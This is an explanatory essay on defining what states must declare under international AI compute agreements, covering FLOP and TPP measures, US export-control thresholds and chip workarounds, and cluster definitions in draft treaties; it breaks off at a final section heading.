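# Defining what must be declared in international AI compute agreements

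## What a compute declaration is and how computing power is measured

A compute declaration is a formal report in which a state tells other states, or an international body, what computing hardware for artificial intelligence (AI) it has and what large computations run on it. "Compute" means computing power. The idea comes from proposals for treaties that would limit or monitor the development of the most capable AI systems. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. They expect most existing chips to come under monitoring because states will declare them when they join a treaty. Satellites, informants and electricity records would then help find whatever the declarations left out.

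An AI compute agreement has to define its scope, meaning the hardware and activities that states must declare. The wording matters because an inspector who finds an unreported data centre can call it a violation only if the agreement required the state to report it.

### Why count computing power

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that works through enormous quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training uses more arithmetic than any other stage of development. The amount grows with the number of parameters and the volume of data, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains. Developers therefore use AI chips, which are processors designed for, or readily used for, training and running AI models, and link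 many of them together. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, took thousands to tens of thousands of chips in 2024, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024).

A treaty could in principle require countries to declare capability, code or data instead of computing power. Capability would be the most direct thing to declare, because governments worry about what a model can do. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, concludes that current techniques for examining models' inner workings are too weak for one party to prove much to another. Code and data are as necessary to training as chips are, but anyone can copy them in minutes and carry them across a border on a drive.

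Chips are different. They sit somewhere, draw power, give off heat and came out of a known factory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists five properties that make compute a good place to check on AI:

- Frontier training cannot do without it, and the amount such training uses has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- Outsiders can detect it, because large-scale training needs large data centres.
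- It is "excludable": a supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas nobody can call back a published algorithm.
- It comes in quantities that people can measure.
- Few companies supply or own it. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

The supply chain also depends on only a few firms further upstream. Koopmanschap and Barten count three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one, the Dutch company ASML, that makes the lithography machines for printing the finest circuits.

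Compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that some specialised systems have shown impressive abilities on far less compute than frontier models use. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes the pessimistic assumptions that algorithms may improve fast and that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small data centres with little loss. It still puts hardware at the centre of verification, because AI cannot run on anything else. The need for hardware is a good reason to keep checking chips. But a treaty threshold also needs some claim that a particular number of operations separates safe models from dangerous ones, which this argument does not establish.

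Compute declarations also face a political objection. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that compute is easy to meter and withhold, which makes it easy for states and large corporations to control. A government that fears exclusion from the technology may see a demand to declare its chips as a first step towards losing them. Even a bare list of sites and capacities can reveal strategic information, a problem the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the "transparency-security tradeoff".

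### Chips, clusters and training runs

A state could declare how many chips it has, their types, where they are and who owns them. It could declare clusters, meaning sets of AI chips in one place or connected so that they can work on one task, or the facilities that house them. Or it could declare training runs, the computations that set or change a model's parameters. The same hardware can appear in all three kinds of declaration, but a verifier (the international body or other state that checks declarations) has very different ways to check each kind.

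A verifier could check roughly whether a state's declared chip stock agrees with production and sales figures. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

It is much harder to tell from sales records where the chips ended up. Epoch AI searched for the buildings using permits, company documents and satellite images, and located facilities holding 15 percent of the same 20.2 million chips. It searched only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Still, the gap suggests that a duty to declare facilities would give the verifier addresses to visit, which a purchase ledger does not.

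A training run is almost invisible from outside. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and utility records can show that it is busy, but neither shows whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions from users of an old one. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computations without cooperation, so a declaration of training runs depends on someone involved reporting them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines an arrangement in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the computers confirms the notice before giving access to them.

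The United States tried a domestic version. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the US government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any very large computing cluster they acquired or built. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It covered two of the three objects, training runs and clusters. Companies reported to their own government, whereas an international declaration would give similar information to rival governments.

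### Declaring, inspecting and banning

A duty to declare an activity does not forbid it, though people new to the subject often think it does. A state that reports a very large cluster is not admitting wrongdoing, and the report alone does not give foreign officials the right to enter the site. That requires a separate right to inspect, which lets the verifier visit a site and compare it with the declaration. A ban is also separate, and applies whether or not the state reports the activity.

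An agreement can set separate compute thresholds for declaration, inspection and prohibition. A state must report anything above the declaration threshold. The verifier may routinely visit above the inspection threshold, which is usually higher, and activity above the prohibition threshold is illegal. The Chemical Weapons Convention already grades its obligations this way for chemicals. If the declaration threshold is well below the prohibition threshold, the verifier knows about sites and runs that are approaching the forbidden level, and a state that wants to cross it secretly must start hiding things much earlier. An undeclared cluster above the declaration threshold is also a breach, even if it is used only for weather forecasting.

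### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in its own form of scientific notation. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but people often confuse them because the abbreviations look alike. A limit in FLOP applies to an activity, whereas a limit in FLOP/s applies to equipment and depends on how fast it can run, so equipment can exceed the limit even when it is switched off.

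AI chip models differ in speed, so a verifier learns little from a count of chips alone. The usual solution is to convert the count into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents and a chip four times as fast counts as 4, so a hall with 2,500 of the faster chips holds 10,000 H100-equivalents.

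Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact, and an H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. States therefore have to give the precision with any speed they declare, because otherwise two states could honestly report speeds for the same machine that differ by a factor of two.

One formula connects the hardware to the training run:

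**total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips deliver in practice. It always falls short of 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 1,000 H100s that run for 30 days at 40 percent utilisation:

- Combined peak speed: 1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.89 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
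- Speed in practice: 9.89 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40 = 3.96 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Time: 30 days × 86,400 seconds = 2.592 × 10⁶ seconds
- Total: 3.96 × 10¹⁷ × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This run is small by the standards of large AI companies, at about one hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations in the revoked American order. But a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which this run would just exceed. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 97,500 H100s running for the same 30 days, or the original 1,000 running for eight years.

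The formula also works in reverse, so a declaration of chips gives information about training. If a state really has only 1,000 H100s, then even at an impossible 100 percent utilisation it cannot perform more than about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision in 30 days. A verifier can calculate this ceiling without inspecting any computers. The true figure is harder to determine. An outsider can hope to establish the number of chips and their rated speed, but running time and utilisation come from the operator's logs. If the verifier knows only that utilisation was between 20 and 60 percent, the highest estimate is three times the lowest.

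### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No international agreement in force requires any state to declare chips, clusters or training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, places international proposals on compute at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Diplomacy this autumn has dealt mostly with other issues.

The fullest recent text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which a group of governments and AI companies signed in Paris on 9 November. It commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents, and it names verification among the urgent priorities. It does not limit compute or require anyone to report it. The published list has nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including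 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. President Macron later spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Neither the United States nor China is on the published list, which matters a great deal for an agreement about hardware.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework he proposed would include common approaches to testing and "basic transparency requirements", and a compute declaration could fit under the second if states wanted one. On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods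 to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Participants in Barbados also discussed access to compute, and wanted shared regional pools of chips so that poorer countries could have some. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

The United States and China have announced two narrower agreements on AI, and neither announcement concerns an inventory of chips. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had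 explained how this would work.

### Two ways to draw the line wrongly

Any threshold can fail by leaving out dangerous activity. The drafters of the American order anticipated this for biology, so they set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Early in 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues knew of no model above the general threshold and of one that appeared to exceed the biological one. Equipment thresholds can fail in the same way. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable external cooling. Run for a year at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is again past the level that MIRI's draft would forbid. An agreement that asked states to report only warehouse-sized facilities would not cover that container.

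Lowering the threshold to catch it causes the opposite failure, because the agreement then covers too much harmless activity to check effectively. According to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the container level. Most activity at these sites is unrelated to training frontier models. Even on hardware that runs AI, most of the work is serving finished models to users, which Amazon's cloud division once put at 90 percent of its workload. Inspectors responsible for tens of thousands of sites would spend nearly all their time confirming that search engines and translation services are what they appear to be.

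## Deciding which chips count

A limit in H100-equivalents only works if the parties agree on which chips to count. The H100 obviously counts, but phones, games consoles and ordinary servers can also run AI models. Drafters can define the chips that count by product name, level of manufacturing technology, the designer's intended use, or performance calculated from a formula. Most of the practical evidence comes from US export controls, which have specified which chips are covered since 2022, and chip companies have designed products to fall outside them ever since.

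### Lists, manufacturing lines and design purpose

A named list is the easiest rule to apply, because an inspector can read the label on a chip and look it up. But it covers only products that its drafters knew about. A manufacturer can release a variant under a new name, and a state that designs its own chips in secret will not submit them for listing.

A manufacturing threshold covers every chip made in factories above a certain level of technology. The industry names each generation of its manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, uses this kind of threshold for its broadest category, "advanced computer chips", which it defines as those made at 28 nanometres or better. Factories reached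 that level around 2011, so the category includes almost every chip that would be useful for training a large model, along with the processors in phones, routers and cars. A verifier could apply the threshold at the factory without knowing what each chip is for, but a state that had to declare every such chip would be reporting billions.

The United States uses a manufacturing threshold to decide which chips are presumed to be restricted. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, introduced this presumption in January 2025. Factories and packaging companies must assume that certain advanced chips belong in the most restricted category unless they can show otherwise. They could do so if the government had approved the chip's designer, if it had approved the company that packaged the chip, or if the designer met criteria written into the rule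 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A treaty could similarly treat large chips from advanced factories as declarable until the designer proves otherwise. The designer is best able to do this because it has the blueprints.

A purpose test classifies a chip by what its designer intended it to do. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", including graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and the small AI units in phones and laptops (NPUs). This definition would cover unusual designs that a formula might miss. But the evidence of purpose consists of marketing material and design documents, and a government that controls the manufacturer can have these written to support the classification it wants. The draft therefore adds that AI chips may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Applying that provision means testing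 what the hardware can do, which requires a numerical threshold. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition to an annex.

### The performance formula

US rules measure a chip by its Total Processing Performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each one the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. An H100 at 16 bits performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, or 989 trillion operations, per second:

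- At 16 bits: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- At 8 bits: 1,978 × 8 = 15,824

An H100 has the same TPP whichever precision its owner declares, because the shorter numbers offset the extra speed at 8 bits. Likewise, a chip reaches the main US threshold of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16, according to technical notes reproduced by the customs broker GOMSA (2026).

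The notes also cover two matters that a treaty would have to settle. If a chip's TPP differs by precision, the highest value counts, so a designer gains nothing by slowing 16-bit arithmetic and leaving 8-bit arithmetic fast. TPP must also be calculated for "dense" matrices. Nvidia advertises the H100 at up to 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes the developer has set half the numbers in a matrix to zero so that the chip can skip them. Counting the skipped operations would double the chip's TPP to 31,664.

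Small differences in wording can produce different thresholds. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP/s and a TPP of 15,824. Another version of the same draft, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rounds these to 990 trillion and 15,840. Over 16 chips, the totals differ by 256 TPP, or 0.1%. This difference has no effect on what anyone can train, but a state that builds up to the limit will want to know which number is legally binding.

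### How Nvidia designed around the 2022 thresholds

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The main category applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

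About a month later Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It was an A100 with the link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the originals' full TPP for AI work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and built its reasoning model R1 on V3. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the level at which their draft would prohibit training. Chips that the 2022 rule did not cover were therefore used for training that a treaty might ban.

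In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the category in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It simplified the text partly because one commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the original. The new version dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also added performance density, which the Compute Law Blog defines as TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

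A density threshold is meant to stop designers from evading the TPP threshold by splitting a chip. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. If a company cut the design into quarters and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could link four of them to recover most of the H100's performance. But each quarter would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, and a density threshold that covered the H100 would cover the quarters too.

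The 2023 rule set these levels for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

- The most restricted category covers a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- A less restricted category covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a summary of later amendments, gives the same three TPP levels. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists its changes, which concern remote access through foreign data centres, licences for five more countries, the factory presumption (now harder to overcome) and the repeal of a January 2025 worldwide licensing scheme. The list includes no new performance levels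 for chips.

Nvidia designed around the 2023 levels too. Its H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. It does arithmetic at 15 percent of the H100's speed, which made it a poor chip for training models. But it has more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes against 80, and reads that memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. Memory speed largely determines how fast a chip can generate text, so the H20 was good for running models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. That summer, the government agreed to grant licences.

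The rules have since added memory speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, so the thresholds look very much as if they were chosen to cover specific products.

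Nvidia twice reduced the capabilities the rule measured and kept as much as it could of everything else. This is evidence from only one company, which had a large market to protect. A duty to declare chips is also less burdensome than a ban on selling them, so chipmakers may have less reason to design around it. But a state that wanted to build up computing power secretly would have a stronger motive than Nvidia's, and could order chips designed to fall outside the rule.

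### What speed leaves out

TPP measures only arithmetic performance. During training, chips must also hold the model in memory, along with running information about how to adjust each parameter. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1,120 gigabytes, the combined memory of 14 H100s. The chips must also exchange results constantly, and slow links leave them idle.

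Scher and colleagues judge that these properties matter less than speed overall, but their draft still applies a memory limit as well as a speed limit. A group of connected chips comes under monitoring if it exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The website version has only the speed limit. The table shows how many chips of each type fit under 16 H100-equivalents and how much memory they would have together.

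| Chip | TPP | Memory per chip (GB) | Chips within the speed limit | Combined memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 16 | 1,280 |
| A100 (released 2020) | 4,992 | 80 | 50 | 4,000 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 106 | 10,176 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,285 | 24 | 47 | 1,128 |

Under the speed limit alone, someone could keep 106 H20s without monitoring, which together have eight times the memory of 16 H100s. The memory limit reduces the number of H20s to 13. Old A100s pose a milder version of the same problem, and they get cheaper every year. The draft's memory limit is meant to prevent illicit distributed training, in which several small sites share one run. A site with enough memory for a whole copy of the model can work for longer before needing to exchange results with the others.

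Chip-to-chip bandwidth is harder to use as a condition, as the A800 showed. The January 2026 rule instead requires exporters to report each chip's link speed, built-in memory capacity and peak power, although only TPP and memory bandwidth determine which chips qualify for case-by-case review. An independent laboratory in the United States must check the technical specifications before export, and may test a sample instead of every chip. A compute declaration could likewise require a full data sheet for each chip model but use only one or two of the figures to decide whether the model counts. Designers have little reason to distort a figure that doesn't affect whether a chip counts, and the verifier would have it on file if the parties later wanted to change the test.

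### Gaming cards, server processors and inference chips

Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card. With a TPP of 5,285, it is faster than an A100, but it has much less memory and no dedicated high-speed link to other cards. US rules exempt chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres only if their TPP is below 4,800, so the 4090 did not qualify. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, and later an RTX 5090 D with a TPP of about 4,750. A treaty that copied the 4,800 threshold without a minimum quantity would require states to declare individual gamers' computers. Under MIRI's limit, a household's cards would not have to be declared until it had 48 of them.

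Server processors are also approaching the threshold. Intel has built matrix-multiplication units into its Xeon server chips since 2023. A 56-core model at its base speed can perform about 115 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of roughly 1,835. That exceeds the lowest US threshold of 1,600, but the processor has nearly 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is only about 1.2 and the US rule does not cover it. A limit on total capacity has no density test. About 138 of these processors, or 69 ordinary two-processor servers, add up to 16 H100-equivalents.

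Regulators have set a threshold too low before. The 2022 US controls included a lower tier for chips that could perform 8 trillion or more operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Apple's 2020 phone chip could already perform 11 trillion. In the 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security made that tier eligible for an existing licence exception for consumer communication devices.

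There is a case for counting inference-only chips, even though they are built to run finished models rather than train new ones and so seem the safest to leave out. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts, and inference chips can do that part. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training and inference chips as AI chips. The US formula puts one inference chip, designed by the American company Groq, in the most restricted category, although it would be very poorly suited to training. The chip is rated at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 6,000, but has only 230 megabytes of on-chip memory.

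### Counting total capacity and excluding the incapable

Scher and colleagues conclude that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft does not rely on one. It adds up the capacity of everything in a cluster and requires monitoring if the total is above the limit and the chips could be configured for training or running AI. This method includes chips that a per-chip minimum would exclude. With a minimum TPP of 2,400 per chip, 10,000 H20s would count as zero, but in a sum they count as about 1,500 H100-equivalents. Nvidia would therefore gain nothing by designing a chip to fall just below such a minimum.

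The draft's weak point is the phrase "could be configured". A phone whose AI unit performs 8 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 64, so about 4,000 such phones add up to 16 H100-equivalents. The draft includes NPUs among AI chips and treats chips in the same place as a networked cluster, so on a literal reading a phone distributor's warehouse would come under international monitoring. The drafters surely do not intend this, and they do refer to "effective" computing capacity, but they do not define "effective".

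In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose excluding facilities that cannot carry out a large training run. Verifiers could identify certain chips as AI chips and ignore the rest, as US export controls do, or ignore sites with only a few AI chips. Either way, states would report what they had and inspectors would confirm it. Distributed training complicates these exclusions, because a site with 5,000 chips may be unable to complete a large run alone but still contribute to one, and a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to train this way. Scher and Thiergart therefore accept that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

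An owner can also make chips incapable of sharing a training run with outside hardware by limiting how they are connected. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and external links that are fast enough to send text to users but too slow for shared training. They think this would need only minor modifications to existing technology. The exclusion would apply to the installation and last only as long as somebody kept checking the cables. They also list inference-only chips among the technologies that should be developed early, so they do not assume that today's inference chips are good enough for the purpose.

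A treaty could set a low minimum performance per chip and add up the performance of every chip above it. The minimum would exclude phones and most laptops, and using the total would remove the incentive to design chips just under a high threshold. Somebody could still design chips just under the minimum, but if it were a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600, the lowest figure in the US rules, a state would have to manufacture, power and link nearly 10,000 such chips to match 1,000 H100s.

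## Deciding which clusters count

Once the parties know which chips count, they have to decide which ones to add together. Sixteen thousand H100s spread evenly across the offices of a thousand companies are of little use for training a large model. The same chips wired together in one hall could perform 10²⁶ operations in under eleven weeks. An agreement on clusters therefore needs a test for when chips form a single cluster, and a size above which a state must declare it.

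### When separate chips make one cluster

Location is the easiest test to apply, because an inspector can walk through a building and count the chips. But it can group chips wrongly. Commercial data centres rent space to many customers, so the chips under one roof may belong to unrelated companies. A single company can also link two buildings with cables and use the chips in both as one machine.

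A connection test is based on how fast data can move between chips. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. A link of 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) can transfer this in about 45 seconds. A standard server with eight H100s has eight 400 Gbit/s connections, which together can transfer it in about a third of a second. Training repeats this exchange many thousands of times, so chips connected by slow links spend most of their time idle.

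Joint use, meaning that the chips work on the same task, is the criterion closest to what governments worry about. It is also the hardest to check, because the evidence is in the operator's software and the operator can regroup the machines overnight.

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a set of AI chips counts if its combined speed exceeds that of 16 H100s, or if its combined memory exceeds the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s have. Chips are counted together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to share work. The draft's examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 and every supercomputer. Two eight-chip H100 servers don't count because they meet the limits without exceeding them. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as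 the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit allows only nine of them.

Because location alone is enough, chips count even if they are switched off or still in boxes. A dealer with 17 boxed H100s in a storeroom has a cluster. A buyer could install those chips within days, so a register that left them out would soon be wrong. Broken chips also count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction.

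The wording still has gaps. The definition begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and the first half, read literally, could include chips that share only an owner. A later article suggests otherwise, since it leaves small holdings alone unless someone combines or networks them. "Physically co-located" could mean in the same rack, building or campus, and only the example of the three servers points to a building. The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, but they apply it to the sum of the links, so thirty home computers with 1 Gbit/s each would exceed it.

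Above the limit, the state must declare the chips, keep them in a declared facility and accept monitoring, so every cluster that must be declared under the draft is also subject to inspection. The state's register must list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

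### Where the number 16 comes from

Scher and colleagues worked back from their limits on training. Their draft requires approval for a training run above 10²² FLOP and bans one above 10²⁴. They then calculated how long an undeclared cluster would need to get there, assuming 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic for the developer:

- Combined peak speed: 16 × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ = 3.16 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
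- Speed in practice: 3.16 × 10¹⁶ × 0.50 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
- Time to 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- Time to 10²⁴ FLOP: one hundred times as long, or about two years

Somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore pass the lower limit in a week, and the drafters accept this. They describe reaching the banned level as "somewhat impractical", which is fair, but a patient developer could do it on unmonitored machines.

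The time needed to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP depends on the precision used in training. At 16 bits, the same chips would take four years. Nvidia's newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers, at twice the speed of 8-bit ones. This extra speed does not raise their count in H100-equivalents, which takes account of the number of bits as well as the number of operations. If developers could train at 4 bits throughout, 16 H100-equivalents of the newer chips would reach the threshold in about a year.

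The drafters also had practical reasons for the limit. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and very few individuals owned that many. A few old games consoles would not reach the limit. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The drafters think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They admit that even 16 will probably be a challenge, and that they chose it partly because anything lower looked less and less feasible. They also say the limit might have to fall to 8, the number of chips in one standard server.

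One reader objected in an online discussion that a limit of 16 H100s seemed a bit too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and by the reader's calculation 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match one, far longer than anyone expects the ban to last. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing about 64 H100s, which would need roughly 50 years to train a comparable model even if better algorithms cut the computation needed tenfold.

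One of the drafters replied that the reader and the draft used different targets. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the reader's figure. The drafter also recommended calculating at 8-bit precision, which would cut the 1,981 years to about 1,000.

I think the reply is right about the arithmetic, and the dispute is really about which training runs are dangerous.

In about six months, 64 H100s could complete the run that the draft bans. The tenfold allowance for better algorithms also looks small for a 50-year period. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, algorithms would exceed the allowance in just over two years. Better algorithms would also weaken their own limit, and they consider 16 H100s sufficient only if the treaty also bans research into such algorithms.

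### The American reporting rules

The United States set its line thousands of times higher. Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied to any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The owner had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The Commerce Department was supposed to write the technical definition. Until it did, a cluster counted if it met all of these conditions:

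- Its machines were in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively", meaning that two machines could count as connected through a third.
- Its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ operations per second.

The order did not say which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed. At 16 bits, reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s. At 8 bits it takes about 51,000, or about 25,000 using Nvidia's advertised figure, which includes skipped operations. An owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued either way about whether the duty applied.

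The order also required a cluster to meet every condition, whereas any one of MIRI's grouping tests is enough. A cluster spread over two data centres, or connected by slower links, would have been outside the order's definition at any size. The MIRI draft groups chips in the same building together even if their links are slower.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal dropped the single-data-centre condition, so sites joined by fast links could count as one cluster, and raised the networking threshold to over 300 Gbit/s. It excluded skipped operations from the computing speed and counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations. It still didn't specify a number format, so the threshold could be 51,000 or 101,000 H100s, depending on the format.

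Companies that had acquired such a cluster, or planned to within six months, would have notified the department each quarter and then had 30 days to answer its questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for clusters and training runs, all of them well-resourced technology firms. In January 2024 it had already sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as AI developers. The government therefore knew most of the likely respondents before it proposed the rule, and the rule's stated purpose was to learn what they could supply for national defence. A treaty verifier, by contrast, would have to account for owners who want to stay hidden.

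The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from November 2024. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry, so a later administration could propose it again without new legislation.

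Other proposals fall between the American line and MIRI's. Two of them, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence for clusters above one speed and ban those above a higher speed. The table takes these limits from Koopmanschap and Barten and converts them to H100s at 16 bits.

| Proposal or rule | Declaration, report or licence above | Ban above |
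|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No ban by cluster size |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 101,000 H100s) |
| US order of 2023, revoked | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 101,000 H100s) | No ban |

Aguirre would ban clusters at the same speed at which the American order only required a report. These authors disagree about how much computing is dangerous, and none of them based a threshold on measurements of which clusters outsiders can find.

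### What outsiders can find

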